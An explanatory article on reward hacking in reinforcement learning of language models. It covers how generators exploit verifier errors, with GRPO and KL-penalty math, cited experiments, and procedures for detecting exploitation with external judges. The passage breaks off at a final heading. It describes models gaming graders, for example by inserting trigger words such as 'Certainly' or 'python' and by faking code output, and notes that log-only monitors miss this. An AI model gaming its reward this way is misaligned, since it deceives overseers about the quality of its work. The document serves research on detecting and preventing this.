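# Generators that exploit their verifiers, and whether training the two together prevents it

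## The two roles, and four ways to train them

Developers often train a language model to reason by scoring the answers it produces. The model that produces the answers is called the generator, and whatever scores them is called the verifier. The verifier is a short program in some systems and a second language model in others. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores as rewards and adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

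Verifiers make mistakes, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a deserved high score from an undeserved one. A generator exploits its verifier when it raises its score by producing answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to keep training the verifier while the generator trains, either as a separate model or inside the same one. Such proposals are usually called joint training, though their methods differ considerably.

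Suppose one model writes mathematical proofs and a second model grades them. The grader reads the problem and the proof, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale. A mathematician could grade the same proof, and that grade would be a ground-truth label, a judgment of correctness that depends on neither model. Training uses the model's grade, but the developer wants a high grade from the mathematician.

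### One training step

A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as particularly popular for reasoning tasks. A step begins with one problem, for which the generator writes several proofs, say four. The verifier grades them 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, 0.375, from each grade and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.41:

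$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the grade of proof $i$ and $G$ is the number of proofs. The results, called advantages, are roughly 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the first proof more probable, the second slightly more probable, and the other two less probable. It repeats this process on other problems.

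*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states the whole objective compactly:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the current generator. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability it gives proof $i$ divided by the probability the generator gave that proof when it was sampled. Clipping removes any benefit from pushing the ratio far from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which limits how much one batch of proofs can change the generator.

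Advantages depend only on how grades differ within a group. If all four proofs get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, even if all four proofs are wrong. A lone high grade, by contrast, produces a large advantage. If one proof out of eight is graded 1 and the other seven are graded 0, the proof graded 1 has an advantage of about 2.6. If that grade was a mistake, the strongest push in the group is towards a wrong proof.

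The last term of the objective is the KL penalty, a cost on how far the generator's output distribution moves from where it started. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before the run, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

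In practice the algorithm samples an answer $y$ to problem $x$ from the current generator and compares the log-probabilities that the current generator and the original assign to it. The penalty is large when the generator often writes answers that the original would almost never have written, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

What the penalty does to a mistaken grade is easiest to see from the best possible outcome of training. For an objective of reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, Lambert derives the optimal generator as

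$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A proof graded 1 thus gains on a proof graded 0 by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula uses the verifier's grade, so a wrong proof that gets a 1 gains by the same factor as a correct one, and a larger $\beta$ shrinks both gains. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't fix the reward. It also cites recent large runs that omitted the penalty, one of them with rule-based rewards. One argument for omitting it is that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

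### Kinds of verifier and the errors they make

The simplest verifier is a rule-based check. For a problem with a numerical answer, a program extracts the generator's final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs the generator's program against tests. Such a check needs no training, but it doesn't suit every task. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes rules and test cases as feasible in mathematics and code, but accurate verification as much harder in general reasoning. Even in mathematics, comparing final answers is not enough to verify a proof, because a theorem often has no final number to compare, and where there is one, a flawed argument can still reach it. Formal proof checkers such as Lean test every step mechanically, but Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) note in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*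 that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof.

A learned scorer can handle more kinds of tasks. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. It may be trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, or on single answers labeled correct or incorrect. Researchers call it a reward model or a discriminative verifier. It scores answers quickly but doesn't give reasons for its scores.

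A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), the model works through the solution and then answers whether it is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". Developers can sample several such analyses and average the scores. One example in the paper compares this method with a discriminative scorer. A customer cancels a $60 cable package and takes one streaming service at $10 plus two more at $10 each, with 20% off the pair. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at $8 instead of $16, and so overstates the saving. The discriminative scorer gives this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier recomputes the $16 and gives it 0.0015. This is one selected case, so it is weak evidence about average performance, but it shows how written reasoning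 could catch this type of error. A developer can also skip the special training and prompt an existing language model to grade, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge.

All of these can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Even rule-based checks can make both. Code can pass every available test and fail on an input the tests omit, and a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail an exact comparison.

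False negatives waste effort, since they push the generator away from correct work, although it may recover by writing the same argument in a form that the verifier accepts. False positives are what exploitation feeds on. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the bookkeeping for a verifier that accepts or rejects (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automated checks). They assume no false negatives, so that the expected reward is

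$$J_R = p_G + p_H$$

where $p_G$ is the probability that the generator produces a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it produces a wrong one that passes. A rising reward curve shows that the sum has grown. It does not show which term grew.

### Why checking may be easier than producing

Hope for learned verifiers rests on the generation-verification gap, which is that people and machines can often recognise a solution they could not have found. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the distinction between recall and recognition in psychology and to the P versus NP question in computer science, which is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. A proposed route is easy to check by following it, but nobody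 knows a fast general method for finding one.

Proofs seem to have the same structure. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the generator's task as discovering a globally consistent chain of deductions, and the verifier's as checking whether a given chain is valid. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) hypothesizes that when the rule for scoring answers is simpler than the rule for producing good ones, a model should need fewer examples to learn the scoring rule. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model whose own output probabilities serve as the score can become a working verifier while its probability of generating a correct response rises by no more than a constant factor.

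Still, checking is not always easier than generating. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that this depends largely on how many correct answers there are. If there is only one, a system that can generate it can also verify a candidate by comparing it with its own answer, whereas a system that can only verify would have to try candidates one after another to find it. As the number of correct answers grows, generating gets easier because any of them will do, but the verifier still has to rule on borderline cases. Proof-writing is partly like this, since a generator needs only one proof and may choose a familiar one, while its verifier must handle any proof it is given, however long or unusual. The complexity-theoretic argument is also about exact checkers. Even if a fast, correct check exists for a problem, a neural network trained on a few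 thousand graded examples may not have learned it.

Anyone who reads papers on the subject should know that "generation-verification gap" also names two measured quantities, which point in opposite directions. For Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, it is the gain in quality from reweighting a generator's answers by the verifier's score:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f)$$

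$J(f)$ is the average true quality of generator $f$'s answers, and the first term is the average after verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. Suppose 40% of the proofs are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 67% of the accepted proofs are then correct, so the gap is about 27 percentage points. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong proofs at the same rate has a gap of zero. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same name for the share of problems for which at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. If those shares are 90% and 70%, the gap is 20 points. A perfect verifier makes the gap of Song and colleagues as large as filtering can make it and reduces the gap of Saad-Falcon and colleagues to zero, so a shrinking gap can mean that the verifier got better or worse,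 depending on the definition.

Both quantities depend on the answers the generator gives at the time of measurement. A verifier that separates good proofs from bad ones before training starts may do worse on the proofs the generator writes a thousand updates later. Developers call this loss of accuracy staleness.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | The verifier during the run | What supplies its labels | Shares weights with the generator? |
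|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier | Stays as it was | Nothing new; any labels date from before the run | No |
| Separate verifier, updated on correctness labels | Trains on the generator's recent answers | Ground-truth labels, such as experts' grades or known answers | No |
| Separate verifier as an opponent | Trains to score the generator's answers below reference answers | Typically the origin of each answer, whatever its correctness | No |
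| One shared model | Changes whenever the generator does | Varies: ground-truth labels, an outside model's scores or the model's own verdicts | Yes |

In the proof example, the first row is a grader that the developer trains once and doesn't update afterward. In the second, mathematicians periodically grade a sample of the newest proofs, and the grader trains on their grades. In the third, the grader sees textbook proofs mixed with the generator's proofs. It earns reward for telling them apart, while the generator earns reward for making that difficult. In the fourth, a single model writes a proof on one prompt and grades a proof on another.

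The last three rows are all forms of co-training, in which the generator and verifier both change in the same run. "Joint training" may refer to any of them, and it conflates three choices that a developer can make separately.

One difference is whether the verifier changes during training. If it stays fixed, a stale verifier can't be corrected within the run. Updating it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a verifier that trains on bad labels can get worse.

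The arrangements also differ in the source of the labels. Suppose the grader accepts proofs that assume what they set out to prove. A mathematician who marks such a proof 0 adds information that the grader lacked. A majority vote over ten readings by the same grader evens out random slips, but if the grader misses the circularity every time, the vote still labels the proof correct. In the opponent arrangement, a correct proof may count as a bad example only because the generator wrote it.

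The remaining choice is whether the two roles share weights. When they do, an update meant to improve proof-writing can also change the grading. If a developer instead copies a model and freezes the copy to use as the grader, the two roles start with the same weights but the verifier stays fixed. A model can also learn both tasks without being trained on its own grades. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train one model to solve problems and verify solutions, then use it to rank a fixed generator's answers.

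Comparing a frozen grader with a shared model that also trains on fresh expert grades varies all three choices at once. If the shared model is harder to exploit, the expert grades may be the reason.

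## Why a generator learns a fixed verifier's mistakes

A fixed verifier makes the same mistakes throughout training, so it keeps rewarding the generator for the same wrong answers. The formula for the optimal generator gives a first estimate of how far the generator will shift toward those answers. Training departs from that estimate, partly because an update on one problem also changes the generator's answers to others.

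### Three cases at the optimum

For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the formula for the optimal generator gives

$$\frac{\pi_\star(a)}{\pi_\star(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training therefore changes the ratio between two answers only if their scores differ.

Suppose that on some prompt the starting generator answers correctly 20% of the time, and 1% of the time it writes a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The verifier scores both kinds of answer 1 and rejected answers 0, so the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors stays at 20 to 1, and errors remain just under 5% of accepted answers. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal generator almost never writes a rejected answer, so accepted errors rise from 1% of its output to nearly 5%. Most developers would accept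 that increase because correct answers rise from 20% to 95%.

The same arithmetic gives a much worse result on a hard prompt. Suppose the starting generator is correct 0.1% of the time and writes an accepted error 1% of the time. Training again preserves the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors, so about 91% of accepted answers are wrong. Correct answers still become about ninety times more common, reaching 9% of the output. The verifier's average score ends close to 1 on both prompts.

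A graded score can do more damage, because it can rank an error above a correct answer. Suppose that on the first prompt the verifier gives errors 1.2 and correct answers 1.0, perhaps because it scores confident prose higher. With $\beta$ at 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of errors to correct answers by $\exp(0.2/0.05) = e^4$, or about 55. Errors go from one for every 20 correct answers to 55 for every 20, about 73% of the two together. The strength of the penalty now matters, which it did not when the scores were tied. With $\beta$ at 0.1, errors would be 27% of the two, and at 0.02 they would be 99.9%. GRPO also shifts the generator towards errors. In a group of three errors at 1.2 and one correct answer at 1.0, the correct answer has an advantage of about −1.7, so the update makes it less likely.

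*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses the pass/fail result as a null model, in which training at the optimum filters out rejected answers and leaves the mix of accepted ones unchanged. Li and colleagues also note that pooling prompts can make this mix appear to change. If a developer pools the two pass/fail prompts above, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong before training, because the hard prompt yields few accepted answers. After training, both prompts yield accepted answers nearly every time, so the pooled share rises to about 48%, even though the share for each prompt stays the same. In the paper's experiment, this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

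### What gradient steps change

Real runs take a limited number of steps towards the optimum, often with little or no KL penalty. Moya and colleagues analyse this kind of training with a fixed pass/fail verifier, using exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. Their simplest example is a single prompt with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. If $p_G$ and $p_H$ are the probabilities of the correct answer and the accepted error, and $p$ is their sum, then

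$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H-p_G)$$

The more common of the two gains on the other because the generator samples it, and so reinforces it, more often. With the easy prompt's starting probabilities, the right-hand side is about −0.15, so errors fall below their initial 5% of accepted answers. With the hard prompt's starting probabilities, it is about +0.009, so errors climb past 91%, slowly at first.

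In a neural network, answers do not have separate parameters, and an update that favours one kind of answer can favour another as a side effect. Moya and colleagues show that the share of errors among accepted answers grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

$\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and $q$ is the current share of errors among accepted answers. The product on the left, called leakage, is positive when the weight changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, leakage might be positive if a generator learns to write in the style of a finished proof and its circular proofs have that style most strongly. The remaining term is never negative and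 grows with $q$, so errors that are already common tend to become more common unless leakage is negative enough to cancel this term. The condition describes one moment of training, and whether it holds can change as the gradients change.

The number of correct answers can rise even as errors make up a growing share of accepted answers, because the verifier is accepting more answers overall. Moya and colleagues simulated one-step decision problems, starting runs with errors at 10%, 30% and 50% of accepted answers. Correctness rose along with the verifier's score in the runs that started at 10%, rose and then fell in those that started at 30%, and fell from the start in those that started at 50%.

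They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint whose ending was right and whose beginning was wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of its answers were correct. If training had only removed the rejected answers from the original mixture, about half of the remaining answers would have been correct. The hint makes the error much easier than the task, so we can't infer much about ordinary problems from the size of the drop, but starting with about as many correct answers as accepted errors clearly did not protect the correct answers.

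Nobody could have told from the training logs that the verifier was accepting wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The generator samples the same answers, receives the same rewards and makes the same updates in both, so the logs are identical and a monitor that reads only the logs cannot tell the cases apart. For the same reason, a penalty computed only from the generator and the verifier cannot guarantee fewer errors without also risking the loss of correct answers. The proof does not cover methods that also use knowledge of the task from another source.

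One such source is an audit, which gives the true label for an accepted answer. Moya and colleagues add a correction to each update to make audited errors less probable. They first remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. On the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their guarantee assumes that the audits cover all the errors the generator produces, so the 95.2% result is an experimental finding on one task.

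### How an error spreads from one prompt to others

Suppose a proof grader accepts circular arguments on every problem. A generator that gets a high grade for a circular argument in algebra may then write more of them in geometry, because the same weights produce both kinds of proof. If the grader accepts circular arguments on only one problem, low grades on the other problems discourage them. Li and colleagues work out how these effects balance.

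In a simplified version, the generator writes some wrong answer $h$ equally often on every prompt, and the verifier accepts a fraction $V$ of its answers on each. A fraction $u$ of the prompts accept $h$. On those prompts $h$ scores 1 against an average of $V$, so the update pushes it up by $1-V$. On the others it scores 0 and the update pushes it down by $V$. The average push is

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V = u-V$$

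An error therefore spreads when the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the generator's current pass rate. Suppose the verifier accepts an error on 60% of prompts. At a pass rate of 50%, training makes the error more likely on average, but once the pass rate reaches 80%, training makes it less likely. For a real network, Li and colleagues weight each prompt by how often the generator writes $h$ in response and by how strongly an update on that prompt affects $h$ on other prompts. The verifier's overall false-positive rate doesn't appear in the result.

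The test used a task small enough to compute every probability exactly. A two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, choosing among the 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and exactly one wrong string, which fixed the false-positive rate. The number of problems sharing the same wrong string varied from one to all 64. Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems.

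When each problem had its own wrong string, the wrong strings' share fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong string, its share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 84.0%. That average is unreliable because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting share. The results were clearer in other training settings. Under GRPO with sampled answers, the share fell by about 10 percentage points with separate strings and rose by 66 with the same string. Under plain gradient descent with the same string, the share reached 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

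Li and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the network on each problem, starting every copy from the same weights. The verifier and its errors did not change. Each doubling of the number of problems that shared a string raised the error share by 0.2 points across the copies, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with about 2.1 points in the single network. When the verifier accepted one string for every problem, the copies kept 95.9% accuracy. This control is the strongest part of the paper because it prevents training on one prompt from affecting the answers to another without changing the architecture.

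The formula is a weaker predictor than the control might suggest. Other effects between prompts are about as large as the one it describes, and the weighted version predicted the direction of the combined effect for 70% of individual prompts. Step size also matters. At the two largest step sizes under Adam, a common optimizer, even a string that only one problem accepted became more likely in all ten runs. The wrong answers were also exact strings that the researchers had planted during earlier training. Nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for a large language model and a real verifier, where a shared error would be a type of bad argument worded differently for each problem.

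Even so, the experiments suggest which verifier errors to fix first. In one test, the verifier accepted two wrong strings for each problem, one shared across problems and one specific to that problem. One patch removed the shared string, and another removed all the problem-specific ones. Each patch eliminated 64 accepted pairs of problem and wrong answer, so counting errors would not distinguish them. Removing the shared string led to higher accuracy than removing the problem-specific ones, by 8 points at the smaller of two step sizes and 38 points at the larger. The verifier's own score stayed at 0.973 or above in every case.

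A stronger KL penalty had a drawback here as well. With separate strings, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned the error share to its starting value but lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserved the original mix of answers, including errors that training on other prompts would have removed.

### Whether training tolerates verifier noise

Several papers report that imperfect verifiers do little lasting harm. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems while deliberately corrupting the test results. When they inverted the results for 20% of groups, the final score stayed within one percentage point of clean training, although the confidence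 interval allowed a loss of 2.9 points. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and substantial from 40%.

Much of this tolerance follows from the algebra. Inverting every pass/fail grade in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If that happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, so with 20% noise it shrinks to 60% of its clean value but keeps its sign. Plesner and colleagues resampled the noise each time a problem came up, so no particular wrong answer could reliably earn a reward. They state that their controlled experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

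There is less evidence from natural errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares leaky and hardened test suites for code in a preregistered experiment. Li and colleagues cite it as finding that rewarded errors did not increase on individual tasks, and that the trained model's wrong programs were ones the starting model already wrote. That would fit the pass/fail optimum, where each prompt keeps its original mix of passing answers.

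In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) argue that the reassuring results depend on treating errors as random. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the prompt and on what the answer contains. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly and build chosen errors into the verifier. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model started at 16.2% accuracy and finished as follows.

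| The verifier's error | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% |

When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. It stopped improving because the verifier accepted nearly everything, which left all advantages at zero. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the output.

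Random and systematic verifier errors can have very different effects because the formula for the optimal generator depends on each answer's expected score. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.5. Correct answers then have an expected score of 1, and wrong answers have an expected score of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one rises by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. If the verifier instead always accepts wrong answers that contain a trigger word, those answers also have an expected score of 1, so neither the score nor the penalty changes their probability relative to correct answers.

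The condition in *Rate or Fate?* also looks less reassuring when the false-positive rate can change during training. The verifier that accepted near misses started with a low rate, but by about step 50 the generator had learned to produce near misses and the rate was close to 1. The verifier then accepted right and wrong answers almost equally often, and in that case the theory predicts no further progress. A developer who measured the verifier before the run would have seen no problem. A verifier with a lower initial error rate can even lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted errors by accepting near misses on only one side of the true value, and the results got worse.

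This distinction explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it, because many systematic errors are harmless. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most settings the model never learned to hit that range reliably, so the error only slowed training. When the verifier instead rewarded the word "python", an instruction-tuned model never wrote it, and its run looked like training without verifier errors. When the verifier rewarded "python" only half the time, the models that had previously collapsed learned almost normally. Li and colleagues' wrong strings were all systematic and equally numerous, but some faded while others came to dominate.

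Whether a generator learns a verifier's mistake depends partly on how often it already produces the error. Egashira and colleagues used many three-word phrases as triggers and recorded whether answers containing each phrase were initially better or worse than average. Answers containing "Let me verify" or "reason step by" were slightly worse. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of initial answers and died out, leaving a final accuracy of about 89%. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8%, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over, with an accuracy of about 2%. Common phrases whose answers were better than average usually led to a plateau.

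The effect of random noise also depends on its pattern. Plesner and colleagues compared different patterns of corruption at the same 10% rate. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.854 when they flipped individual test results independently, and 0.891 when they inverted whole groups. The lower figure comes from only two runs. Independent flips can change which answer in a group looks best, whereas inverting a group either preserves the ranking or reverses it.

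The results on systematic errors are the safer guide for a developer with a learned verifier, because a model that misjudges one circular proof will probably misjudge the next. Plesner and colleagues tested learned verifiers, with one run each. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator reached 0.869 on executed tests, close to the 0.884 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score on those tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the score the judge gave it kept rising.

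Occasional ground-truth rewards can help without any change to the verifier. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with an exact one on every tenth step, and this mostly repaired the runs that had plateaued. The "python" run still collapsed on that schedule and needed the exact verifier every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

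### Adversarial images

People sometimes compare exploiting a verifier to attacking an image classifier. The attacker searches for a tiny change to an image's pixels that makes a fixed classifier give the wrong label. Training a generator against a fixed verifier is also a search for inputs that a learned function misjudges. Good average accuracy gives little protection in either case, because the search is for the exceptions.

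The usual attack on an image classifier, however, follows the classifier's gradient to a weak point and alters one image. GRPO uses only the verifier's scores for answers the generator happened to write, not its gradient. It also changes the generator's weights, so a trick that works on one prompt can reappear on prompts the verifier has never scored. An attacker keeps the pixel changes small so that the true label stays the same, whereas GRPO's KL penalty discourages improbable answers whether they are right or wrong. An error the generator already writes often therefore incurs little penalty. As a result, a verifier may have many weaknesses that a gradient attack would find immediately but a generator never samples, such as the word "python" in the case of the instruction-tuned model.

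## Measuring exploitation while the verifier stays fixed

Training logs can look the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so a developer who wants to detect exploitation needs grades from another source. Those grades are fairly easy to interpret when the verifier is fixed. If the outside grader doesn't change either, growing disagreement between the two must come from a change in the generator's answers.

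### A monitoring procedure

The developer starts by choosing an external judge, a scorer that shares no weights with the generator or the verifier and whose scores are not used as reward. The judge can be an expert, a stronger language model, or an exact checker that is too slow to run on every training answer. It helps if the judge has information the verifier lacks, such as a reference solution. The judge's version and prompt should stay the same throughout, because otherwise an update by its provider could look like a change in the generator.

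At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator's weights), the generator writes new answers to a fixed number of prompts, and both the verifier and the judge score them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, drew 1,000 math training problems per checkpoint and used GPT-4o as the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used 300 held-out medical or science prompts every 25 iterations and a panel of three models as the judge. Training prompts show what the generator is learning from the rewards, and held-out prompts show whether it carries over to new questions.

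The developer needs more answers to detect a smaller gap. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 50 that the judge rejects and rejects 10 that the judge accepts. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. With 300 answers and the same proportions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the developer could detect a 4-point gap but not a 2-point one.

The developer then plots both scores against training steps, starting before the first update. The initial gap between them reflects the verifier's errors on the original generator's answers, so later changes in the gap matter more than its size. If both scores rise, the generator is probably improving. If the training score rises and the judge's score stays flat, most of the additional answers the verifier accepts are wrong. If the judge's score falls, the generator is losing correct answers it used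 to give.

The curves don't show what the generator has learned to do, so someone should also read the accepted answers to prompts where the verifier rejected the previous checkpoint's answer. Another model can reword these answers without changing their content, and the verifier can score the new versions. A large drop in score suggests that the verifier was rewarding the wording, although the rewording may also have introduced mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, cites a GRPO run against a process reward model, which scores each step of an argument. About 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after rewording.

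The stopping rule should be written down before the run. One reasonable rule is to stop when the judge's score has been more than two standard errors below its best value at two checkpoints in a row, and then return to the best checkpoint. Waiting for the training score to fall doesn't work. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

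### Errors in the external judge

The judge makes mistakes too. If it accepts a fraction $s$ of correct answers and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, and the generator's true accuracy is $q$, the judge's average score is

$$sq + f(1-q)$$

With $s$ at 0.95 and $f$ at 0.10, a true accuracy of 50% is measured as 52.5%, and a fall to 40% is measured as a fall to 44%. The measured curve is slightly wrong in height and slope, but it changes direction at the same point as the true curve.

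That holds only while $s$ and $f$ stay constant, and training can change both. Suppose 20% of the generator's answers exploit the verifier and the judge accepts half of them. The exploitation adds only 10 points to the gap. If the judge accepts all of them, the exploitation adds nothing, and both curves rise together as if the generator were improving. A gap can also open without any exploitation, if the generator starts writing correct answers in a format that the judge rejects.

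Experts should therefore grade a sample of the answers that both the verifier and the judge accept, as well as the ones on which they disagree. If the experts find no errors in 100 randomly chosen answers that both accept, probably fewer than 3% of all such answers are wrong. The sample has to come from late in the run, because a judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on the ones training produces. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against two human annotators on 1,000 answers from ordinary models and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time.

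### Two early measurements

A verifier's mistakes can cause trouble even when the generator doesn't change. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier on grade-school problems, labeling each sampled solution by whether it reached the right final answer. At test time, a fixed generator wrote many solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the larger samples eventually included wrong solutions that the verifier scored too highly.

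Sampling more solutions can make a fixed verifier more likely to select a wrong one. If one solution in 1,000 is an error that the verifier ranks above every correct solution, the chance of drawing at least one such error is about 10% with 100 solutions, 33% with 400, and 96% with 3,200. A larger sample is also more likely to contain a correct solution, but that benefit levels off.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall during reinforcement learning. Collecting enough human grades would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human graders. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a generator against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model, without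 using those scores in the reward. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They found that a short formula fitted the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original. Then

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where the first formula is for reinforcement learning and the second is for picking the best of $n$ samples. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two. Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1/2, the score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7. If $\beta$ is 1/3, it peaks at 2.46, at a divergence of about 55. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the generator could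 train against them for longer before its gold score fell. The formula for best-of-$n$ also passed a real test, since Gao and colleagues chose it using samples of up to 1,000 and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

These constants depend on the set-up, so a developer can't use them to choose a stopping point for another verifier. The gold model is also a convenient ground truth, since it has the same architecture as the proxies and supplied their labels. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

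### A verifier that tested well and failed in training

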